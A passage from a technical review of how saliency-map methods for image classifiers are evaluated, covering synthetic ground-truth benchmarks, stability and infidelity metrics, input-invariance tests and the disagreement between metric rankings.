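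The grid test assumes that the evidence for each class is only in its own cell. In a grid of STL-10 photographs, the water behind a bird could be evidence for "ship", so a faithful map for "ship" would score lower for highlighting it. The networks also weren't trained on grids. A related test uses mosaics and a measure called Focus, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that Focus depends on where the importance falls, not on how much each part matters. A map can also place all its importance in the ship's cell but highlight the hull when the network relies on the funnel.

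Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, created a dataset with a reference answer for individual pixels, designed for class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. The classifier has to recognise circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small, which makes them difficult for coarse maps. The backgrounds have the same distribution for all six classes, and the test images use backgrounds that weren't in the training set.

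Domeniconi and colleagues assume that the networks rely on the shape because they reached about 99 per cent accuracy. The crowded backgrounds are useful because an edge detector would highlight much more than the shape. But to recognise an empty circle, the network must also detect that there is no fill. The background visible inside the circle is evidence, like the gap in a handwritten 3, so highlighting it would wrongly count as an error if the reference covered only the outline.

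### Removing parts of a bird

The dataset FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), makes it possible to measure what each network depends on. It contains computer-generated birds from 50 classes. A class is a particular combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, which come in different shapes and colours. Because the pictures are artificial, a part can be removed cleanly, leaving whatever was behind it. The importance of part Sⱼ is the resulting fall in the class score:

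gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ)

If the classifier's score falls from 5 to 2 without the beak and stays at 5 without the feet, the reference importance is 3 for the beak and 0 for the feet. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has trained on images like the altered ones. The reference importance is also valid for a classifier that makes mistakes.

According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the FunnyBirds score is the average of three measures. Completeness measures whether the map includes the parts the network needs. Correctness measures how well the importance the map gives each part correlates with the change in output when that part is removed. Contrastivity measures whether the map highlights the right parts when it explains a different class.

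As in a deletion test, removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace each other, such as a beak and a tail when either is enough to identify the bird. Training on incomplete birds may make such parts more common, because it rewards the network for using several parts. The network could also differ from one trained only on complete birds, so a method's score on FunnyBirds might not apply to ordinary classifiers.

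Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted FunnyBirds to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. Some classes differed only in colour, so the silhouette version kept 47 of the 50. They trained a ResNet-50 on 47,000 silhouettes, and it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89. They tested nine saliency methods across the three kinds of data, six of them on silhouettes, and reported significant limitations.

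Removing parts works less well with silhouettes, where an eye inside the head is invisible because both are white. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove the eye by setting its pixels to black, which makes a hole in the head. The eye's reference importance then measures how the hole changes the network's output rather than how much the network relied on the eye.

### Networks built by hand

If researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know exactly what function it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks this way, each with one particular behaviour. The hand-built networks take tables of numbers instead of images, but several of the methods tested on them are also used for images.

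One network has inputs that cancel the effect of others. A simple function with this behaviour is

f(x, c) = ReLU(x − 10c)

At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 0, but it would be 1 without c, so c cancels the effect of x. The gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 0). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives (0, 0), because the function is flat along the whole path. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs. If x comes first, it adds 1 and c then subtracts 1. If c comes first, neither changes the output. The averages are 0.5 for x and −0.5 for c, which shows that the two inputs have opposing effects.

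The results for the hand-built network fit this example. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error against the reference answer, where lower is better:

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

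Shapley value sampling did much better than integrated gradients on the hand-built network but slightly worse on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are exactly zero. If so, a method that fails on a hand-built network may fail much less severely on a trained one.

Knowing the function doesn't guarantee a single reference answer, as the two-pixel example showed. Lee and colleagues derive their references by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually 0, which suits methods that measure contributions relative to that baseline. The tests are better suited to finding mistakes in code. For example, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have been perfect. Lee and colleagues found that a popular software library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced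 the error to 0.

For images, Lee and colleagues used trained networks. They placed geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, which were either unrelated to the label (balanced) or partly predictive of it (imbalanced). They then measured the share of importance that fell on the object:

| Method | CNN, balanced | CNN, imbalanced | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, imbalanced |
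|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient × input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

The convolutional network's maps changed considerably when the background became useful, so they can't depend on salience alone. This is consistent with the watermark study, because the background may have been a stronger cue for these networks than the watermark was for the cat and dog classifiers.

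The lower shares for the transformer are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that a transformer draws on distant patches more freely. If so, the maps could be accurate. Alternatively, the methods may work less well on transformers. On the balanced images, the CNN averaged only 86 per cent accuracy and the transformer 82 per cent, so we can't assume that they relied on the object alone.

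### From synthetic images to STL-10

A good score on synthetic images is weak evidence that a saliency method will work on STL-10. In the synthetic tests, the important pixels usually form one separate object or mark. In an STL-10 photograph of a ship, the hull, funnel, water and horizon may all contribute to the classification, and the classifier can use some in place of others. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. Lee and colleagues warn that results on hand-built networks may not represent performance in the real world.

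A failure on one of these tests is more informative if its cause could also occur in photographs. Feature leakage could, since ships in photographs can appear in different positions, like the digits in BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues also removed pixels and retrained networks on four standard image datasets. As in BlockMNIST, the gradients of ordinary networks often failed to identify the useful pixels, while those of adversarially trained networks did better. The retraining test has its own weaknesses, but the similar results make it less likely that the failure is specific to BlockMNIST.

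The method of Zhou and colleagues could be applied directly to STL-10. For example, a researcher could randomly reassign the labels "ship" and "truck", add a faint stripe to the images now labelled "ship" and train a network on the relabelled images. The images would be real photographs apart from the stripe. However, the network would learn to detect the stripe, and recognising ships would not help it predict the labels, so the test would provide little evidence about saliency maps of an ordinary ship classifier.

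Keeping more of the original labels would make the task more natural, but the reference answer would become less precise. Zhou and colleagues work this out with the Shapley value, applied to accuracy instead of the class score. For a network with perfect accuracy, the altered region should receive a share of at least

1.5 − r

The acceptable share is 100 per cent when r = 0.5 and 70 to 100 per cent when r = 0.8. When r = 1, all the original labels are intact, and the acceptable share is 50 to 100 per cent because the network may use the stripe alone or both the stripe and the ship.

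## Stability when the input changes slightly

Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness because the test needs no reference answer. A researcher changes the image slightly, checks that the classifier's output has stayed the same and compares the saliency maps for the two versions. But a method can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable, even though the map contains no information about the classifier.

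A faithful saliency map must sometimes change sharply when the image changes only slightly. Suppose the class score is the larger of two pixel values, max(x₁, x₂). The gradient is (1, 0) for the image (0.50, 0.49) and (0, 1) for the image (0.49, 0.50). The images look the same and both score 0.50, but the gradient has moved entirely from one pixel to the other. Both gradients are correct, because a small change to the darker pixel has no effect on the score.

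The Shapley values with a black baseline change only slightly, from (0.255, 0.245) to (0.245, 0.255). But if the classifier's score jumps between two similar images, the Shapley values must jump too, because they add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

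L(x) = max ‖M(x) − M(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all images y within ε of x

Here M(x) is the saliency map of x, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. In the example above, the two images give a ratio of 100 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley value. The gradient's ratio grows without limit as the images get closer to the tie.

Because nobody can try every nearby image, researchers in one study searched for the worst one, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The search computed 200 maps per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slower. On 100 MNIST test images, small changes significantly affected every method tested, and LIME most of all, which the researchers attribute to its scoring of whole regions. Even random noise sometimes changed the LIME and occlusion maps dramatically while barely changing the class probability. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost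 invisible change that produced a very different gradient map but lowered the class probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

LIME's result is more striking because its search was shorter, and a longer search could only have found a larger ratio. But LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same image give different maps. If the maps differ by 0.05 because of this sampling and the images are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 50 even if the change to the image had no effect. The estimate also depends on scale. Halving every score halves L, although the heatmap looks the same, so comparing methods requires maps on a common scale.

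Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether a map should be stable when the classifier isn't. They imagine a classifier that relies on the object in every image and on background noise in some. An engineer looking for faults needs the map to show that noise. A scientist who uses the classifier to learn about the objects would want a map of the parts it uses consistently, and that map may need to be more stable than the classifier.

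### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a simpler measure of stability, called max-sensitivity:

max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖, over all images y within r of x

It doesn't divide by the distance between the images, so it stays finite even where the gradient jumps. A constant map gets the best possible value, 0, and they therefore pair max-sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity:

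infidelity = E[(I · M(x) − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²]

I is a random change subtracted from the image, and I · M(x) multiplies the change at each pixel by that pixel's score and adds the results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the map as a prediction of how the class score will change. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction.

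Take the linear classifier 3x₁ + x₂ and the image (0.2, 0.9) again. Turning pixel 1 black means I = (0.2, 0), and the class score falls by 0.6. The gradient, (3, 1), predicts 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is exact. Gradient × input, (0.6, 0.9), predicts 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This table gives the infidelity of four maps for two kinds of change:

| Map | One pixel turned black, chosen at random | Both pixels turned black together |
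|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, (0.6, 0.9) | 0.119 | 0.325 |
| (7.5, 0) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Blank map, (0, 0) | 0.585 | 2.25 |

Because the classifier is linear, the gradient gets a perfect result for any change. Gradient × input does badly, even though its scores are the exact contributions of the two pixels, because the formula multiplies them by the change a second time. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing such maps separately, with a version of the formula that treats each score as the predicted change. Gradient × input then has an infidelity of 0.

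The map (7.5, 0) assigns zero to pixel 2, but it scores perfectly when both pixels always turn black together, because that test checks only the total. Yeh and colleagues prove that which other methods score best also depends on how the pixels are changed. The gradient scores best when single pixels change very slightly, occlusion when single pixels are removed, and the Shapley value when random sets of pixels are removed with suitable probabilities. Deletion curves similarly depend on the replacement value.

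"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" also reports a test of whether infidelity agrees with what people can learn from a map. Two networks were trained on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half each network used. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the gradient (infidelity 0.55), 50 per cent with SmoothGrad (0.38), 53 per cent with integrated gradients (0.35) and 88 per cent with a map designed to minimise infidelity (0). Lower infidelity therefore went with more correct guesses, but there were only 32 answers per method, so the first three methods are just one correct answer apart. The fourth map minimised infidelity for the removal of the left or right half of the image, so it was designed for the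 question the participants had to answer.

### Does smoothing make a map less faithful?

On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad not only made maps more stable but also reduced their infidelity. Lower is better for both measures, and integrated gradients is here without its multiplication by the image:

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Max-sensitivity with SmoothGrad | Infidelity | Infidelity with SmoothGrad |
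|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.23 | 4.13 | 1.84 |

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that smoothing increases stability but reduces fidelity. They define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so any change from smoothing counts as a loss. They prove that this loss is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, and in their experiments it grew steadily as the noise increased.

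A one-pixel classifier shows how both results can be right. Its score equals the pixel value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a pixel value of 1.1, the gradient is 0. If we add uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the pixel falls below 1 in 40 per cent of the copies, so the smoothed gradient is 0.4. Lowering the pixel from 1.1 to 0 reduces the score by 1. The gradient predicts no change, and the smoothed gradient predicts a fall of 0.44, which is closer. But lowering the pixel by only 0.05 leaves the score unchanged, as the gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient predicts a fall of 0.02.

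Sarpong and Commey argue that the conflict is between fidelity at a single input and fidelity averaged over nearby inputs, rather than between fidelity and stability. The infidelity metric, when computed with large changes to the input, favours explanations with high average fidelity over nearby inputs.

Ye and Farnia also use "stability" in a different sense, for how little the map changes when the network is trained on different data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images. Smoothing raised the mean SSIM between the gradient maps from only 0.163 to 0.227 and doubled the overlap between their 500 highest-scoring pixels, from 0.061 to 0.122. It slightly lowered the SSIM for Grad-CAM, from 0.872 to 0.846.

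Two separately trained networks may use different pixels, and smoothing can hide this difference. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend favouring fidelity when the aim is to find out why a network made a mistake, and stability when it is to learn about the subject of the images, such as which parts of a retinal photograph are related to anaemia.

### Adding a constant to every image

All these tests have to deal with the possibility that the classifier itself responds to the change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ruled this out. They added the same constant m to every MNIST image and corrected the network so that its outputs stayed identical. A unit in the first layer computes w · x + b, where b is its bias. They replaced b with b − w · m, which gives

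w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a saliency map should not be affected by any transformation that does not affect the network, a requirement they call input invariance. In their main experiment, they subtracted 1 from every pixel value, so black went from 0 to −1 and white from 1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. Every unit in the network then received the same total input as before, and the slope of the output with respect to each pixel was unchanged.

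The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. The maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 changed. Integrated gradients with a black baseline did not change, because black was redefined as the new lowest pixel value. SmoothGrad maps changed only when those of the method being smoothed did.

In the two-pixel example, the shifted image is (−0.8, −0.1) and the corrected classifier is 3x₁ + x₂ + 4. The score is still 1.5, but gradient × input changes from (0.6, 0.9) to (−2.4, −0.1).

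Kindermans and colleagues then used the shift to plant a picture in the map. They drew a cat and worked out the m that would make gradient × input reproduce the drawing for one chosen digit:

m = (drawing) / (∂S/∂x) − x, pixel by pixel

The shift stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. A cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, even though the network's outputs had not changed. It did not appear in the map from PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the training data, so the reference moves with the shift.

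A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the map changed because the question did. The scores (−2.4, −0.1) are exactly what integrated gradients gives the original classifier with a white baseline, and after the shift 0 does encode white. In the cat experiment, 0 in the new encoding corresponds to −m in the old one, so the map compares the digit with a negative of the planted pattern. If the researcher shifts the baseline together with the images, integrated gradients passes for every possible m, since

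(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

The "black" baseline failed on the cat because it was a uniform image, whereas a shifted black image would have contained the cat.

This reply works for a method whose user chooses the reference point knowingly. It works less well for gradient × input, where the reference is always 0 and a change in preprocessing can alter what 0 means without anyone noticing. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix the problem for many of the methods, but they add that other transformations might need other corrections. They also worry about audio and text, where people can't check a map by looking for a recognisable object.

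### When the prediction changes too

Ordinary changes to a photograph can change the classifier's output. If a rotated ship is classified as a "truck", a different map may be the correct one. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore discard every pair of original and altered images for which the classifier's top class changes. They tested four saliency methods on four architectures, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). The changes were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, extra brightness, noise and strong JPEG compression.

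They score each remaining pair by averaging the SSIM, the rank correlation ρ rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2, and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map. These are the averages for ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Rescaled rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
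| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. LIME's score of 0.582 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.16 by the paper's formula, and unrelated maps score 0.5. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar nevertheless read LIME's score as a sign that it preserves the ranking of features fairly well.

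They report that without the filter, the prediction changes in up to 99 per cent of the pairs. This figure comes from the shifted, brightened and compressed images in CIFAR-10 and COCO, for which they had not fine-tuned the classifiers. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged the 32 × 32 images to 224 × 224 and kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, they attached a new output layer without fine-tuning it. Predictions from such classifiers change easily. On ImageNet, which the networks were trained for, the filter kept 63.3 per cent of pairs on average.

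Even that number is doubtful. In another table, the highest survival rates for each of the five changes, across all networks and datasets, average only 41 per cent. The filter is still a good idea, but the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often predictions change in a test of a well-trained classifier.

Grad-CAM's lead also needs careful interpretation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the map of a rotated image with the original map without first undoing the rotation, so even a map that follows the object perfectly is penalized. Coarse maps like Grad-CAM's are penalized less. On a 7 × 7 grid stretched to 224 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift is less than one cell.

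### Images the classifier treats alike

The top class can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore proposed a measure in December 2025 that also limits the change in the class score. Two images count as similar if

|S(x) − S(y)| ≤ δ and ‖x − y‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is now a distance. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness or OSR, is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of similar images. To produce those images, they train a small generative network for each image they want to explain, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

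Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the better CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the worse one. The newer measure, OSR, ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the saliency method rather than the network.

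A constant order could simply reflect the size of each method's scores, because OSR measures the distance between maps. Without rescaling, a method whose scores are always small would rank well on every network. The limit on changes in the class score is also loose. The examples use δ = 5, and if the other scores don't change, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the class against each of the others by about 150. As printed, the training formula penalises images whose score has fallen by less than δ, so it pushes the generated images' scores away from the original score.

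SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity. This conflicts with the gains that Yeh and colleagues reported, though the two teams measured fidelity differently. Kiourti and colleagues added up the scores of random sets of pixels and tested how well the sums predicted the effect of removing those pixels. This measure puts a gradient that isn't multiplied by the input at a disadvantage.

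### Rewarding the right changes

A constant map does perfectly on OSR and on the stability suite. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, prevent this by also requiring the map to change when the prediction does. Their measure has two parts:

- **Consistency** is the mean SSIM between maps when a change to the image leaves the prediction the same. They undo any rotation, shift or flip of the map before comparing.
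- **Sensitivity** is the mean of 1 − SSIM when the prediction differs, either because the image changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the network's training.

COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. Pure noise has high sensitivity but almost no consistency, so it also scores close to 0. A mixture of the two can score higher. If a method's maps have a mean SSIM of s whether or not the prediction changes, its COSE is 2s(1 − s), which peaks at 50 per cent when s = 0.5. Only a score above 50 per cent therefore shows that the maps change more when the prediction changes than when it stays the same.

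Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets. They trained the classifiers on the same kinds of altered image used in the tests, so the alterations were familiar. Grad-CAM had the highest average score, 64.66 per cent, against 61.33 for integrated gradients and 57.94 for SmoothGrad. But Grad-CAM scored only 44.01 per cent for ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 60.05 for integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad highlights miss the small details that separate similar species.

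Another possible reason is that the classifier depends on the same pixels even when its prediction changes. For example, it may look at the beak to identify either of two species. Faithful maps for the two predictions would then be nearly the same, and COSE would count this against the method.

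## Do metrics agree on which method is best?

Grad-CAM has the best average COSE score but scores low on bird species, so a ranking of saliency methods may not hold for a new network or dataset. Rankings can also change with the metric, and even from one image to the next.

### How an average hides a reversal

To find out whether two metrics agree, researchers usually compute a rank correlation, as they do for two saliency maps, but with methods in place of pixels. The ranks in this example are invented, and 1 is best:

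| Method | Deletion | Infidelity | Insertion | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |

Deletion and infidelity put the methods in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Between deletion and insertion it is −0.8. Some studies use Kendall's τ instead, which compares the methods two at a time. If there are no ties,

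τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Deletion and insertion agree only about B and C, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

A and B have the same mean rank, which hides the fact that B is second on every metric while A is last on insertion. The mean also depends on which metrics are included. If we add a second version of the deletion test that ranks the methods in the same order as the first, A's mean rank falls to 1.75 and A alone ranks first, even though the added test tells us nothing new about it.

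### Good on average, uncertain on the next image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the metrics themselves. Without correct maps they couldn't check whether a metric was right, so they measured its reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results. They took the statistics from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. In their analogy, the network is the person who takes the tests, each saliency method is a test, and each image is a rater. They looked at three kinds of reliability:

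- **Inter-rater reliability:** whether different images rank the methods in the same order.
- **Inter-method reliability:** whether the methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image.
- **Internal consistency:** whether different metrics give similar scores to one method's maps.

They tested AOPC by removing pixels most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Their third metric, which they call faithfulness, replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' saliency scores with the resulting falls in the class probability. They ran each metric on all 10,000 test images with two replacements, the dataset's mean colour and random colours. The classifier was a single convolutional network with 86 per cent accuracy.

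The four saliency methods were gradient magnitude, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores), and DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. An edge detector served as a control.

With MoRF, gradient × input came first when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. The order was nearly the reverse with LeRF, where the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input came last.

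Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses. Second, when a map includes negative scores, LeRF starts by removing the pixels that count most strongly against the class. This should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so the probability could barely rise. The signed methods did worse than random deletion on the full set, but better on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80 per cent.

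For inter-rater reliability, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are random. With many images and no ties, it is roughly the average rank correlation between the orders from two randomly chosen images. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.65 are unreliable. These are the values for AOPC after 100 deletions and for the faithfulness metric:

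| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

When only two methods are compared, alpha is about (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which one method beats the other. If one method wins on 60 per cent of images, alpha is only 0.04. An alpha of 0.48 corresponds to winning on 85 per cent, and 0.65 to about 90 per cent.

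A method can be clearly better on average without being a safe choice for a particular image. If A beats B on 60 per cent of 10,000 images, the margin of error is only about one percentage point, so A clearly wins more often. But B still has a 40 per cent chance of scoring better on the next image. Testing more images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't lower that chance. A researcher needs the average to choose a default method, but a doctor looking at one scan can learn little from it about whether that scan's map is faithful.

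Even a perfect metric could have a low alpha, because it would rank the methods differently if one were more faithful on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of ships. Tomsett and colleagues did find that all the metrics' scores depended on the class. They left out a fourth kind of reliability, whether a repeated test gives the same result, because the network and the saliency methods involve no randomness. But replacing pixels with random colours does introduce randomness, and repeating the test with new colours would show how much of the disagreement between images is noise.

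The other two kinds of reliability are harder to interpret, because the class score of some images falls easily whichever pixels are deleted. Every method gets a large AOPC on these images, which raises the correlation between methods even if the metric doesn't separate good maps from bad ones. With MoRF and without the edge detector, this correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67. The same effect could explain the correlation of 0.77 between DeepSHAP's MoRF and LeRF scores. A high AOPC is good for MoRF and bad for LeRF, so unless the published figures reverse one of the signs, this correlation means that DeepSHAP mostly did well by one metric on the images where it did badly by the other.

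Tomsett and colleagues use their results for one network to illustrate that the metrics can be unreliable. They don't claim that this is true everywhere, and they recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own data.

### Three fake methods

Another way to test a metric is to give it maps that should score poorly. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

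They first looked for metrics that duplicate each other. They called two metrics potentially redundant if Kendall's τ between their rankings of the twelve methods was above 0.9, which means the rankings disagree on the order of at most three of the 66 pairs of methods. Two measures of map concentration were above this threshold on every network and dataset. Max-sensitivity and a variant that uses the average change instead of the largest were above it on ImageNet, but their τ on CIFAR-10 was 0.88.

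The six faithfulness metrics agreed much less. No two were significantly correlated on all three combinations of network and dataset. Most also gave different results when the replacement value changed from black to white, random or uniform values, with τ sometimes below 0.2. The exception was Selectivity, a deletion test that removes patches instead of pixels, where τ stayed above 0.85.

None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies low on every network and dataset. On ResNet-50, pixel flipping and Selectivity both ranked random noise high. A metric that checks whether the class probability rises steadily as pixels are restored ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

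The result for random noise is the most damaging, because a random map contains no information about the image or the network. Random noise may have scored well because deleting scattered pixels creates many sharp edges, the effect that Srinivas and Fleuret described. The central spot is a weaker test because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, so the spot can mark many of the pixels that the network uses even though it ignores the network. A metric that gives the spot a reasonably good score may be right about that map, even though the method that produced it is useless.

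Stassin and colleagues also fault the local Lipschitz estimate for ranking the edge detector among the most stable methods, since they expected edges to respond to every small change. But an edge detector subtracts neighbouring pixel values, so a small change in the image can change its map only a little, and the high ranking may be correct. The random map usually did well on the two tests based on randomization, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise.

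### From Fashion-MNIST to STL-10

Small, simple images can make every method look good. In *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023) drew MoRF and LeRF curves for the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. They used a small fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and set deleted pixels to zero.

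| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Methods with good curves |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.3% | All three |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | Integrated gradients only |
| STL-10 | 66.3% | Integrated gradients, then the gradient |

Guided backpropagation looked as good a choice as any on Fashion-MNIST, but it did badly on STL-10, where the gradient came close to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did best on both datasets, but replacing pixels with zeros favours it if its baseline is also zero. Apicella and colleagues also judged the curves by eye and didn't report the areas under them, so we can't tell how large the differences were.

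They then used the winning maps as masks, keeping only the pixels in each image with a positive integrated-gradients score for the correct class, and trained the network further on the masked images. On STL-10, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 98.2 per cent. But making the masks for the test images also required the correct class, so the gain may not show that the maps find the right pixels. A mask made for "ship" may differ in shape from one made for "truck", and the network could learn to infer the class from that shape, just as a retrained network can recognise a digit from the hole left when its pixels are removed. They acknowledge that the correct class is not known for a new image.

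*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared many more methods on eight datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. On MNIST, most methods beat a random map on nearly every metric. On Fashion-MNIST, whose images have the same format, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family did much worse than the rest.

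The clearest reversal in these tests was between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT with many reference images and averages the results, so it takes far more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better for 60 to 80 per cent of images on most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better for most images on almost every metric. Someone who chose DeepSHAP after testing only on ImageNet would therefore use more computation and get worse scores on MNIST. But each dataset also had a different network (a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet), so the reversal may be due to the classifier rather than the images.

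Results of randomization tests also varied by dataset. Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if the absolute rank correlation between its maps before and after full randomization was above 0.2. XRAI, which scores regions of the image with integrated gradients, failed on some datasets but passed on MNIST, the only one on which its inventors had run the test. Guided backpropagation had relatively high correlations on all eight datasets.

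On one point, Gevaert and colleagues seem to contradict the earlier studies. They conclude that the replacement value hardly matters, because scores from different versions of the same metric were strongly correlated. For deletion on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.87 between constant and blurred replacements and 0.85 between constant and random ones. But they computed these correlations across images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. Such a correlation can be perfect even if the ranking of the methods reverses. This invented example gives deletion areas, where lower is better:

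| Method and replacement | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, black | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B, black | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A, blurred | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B, blurred | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

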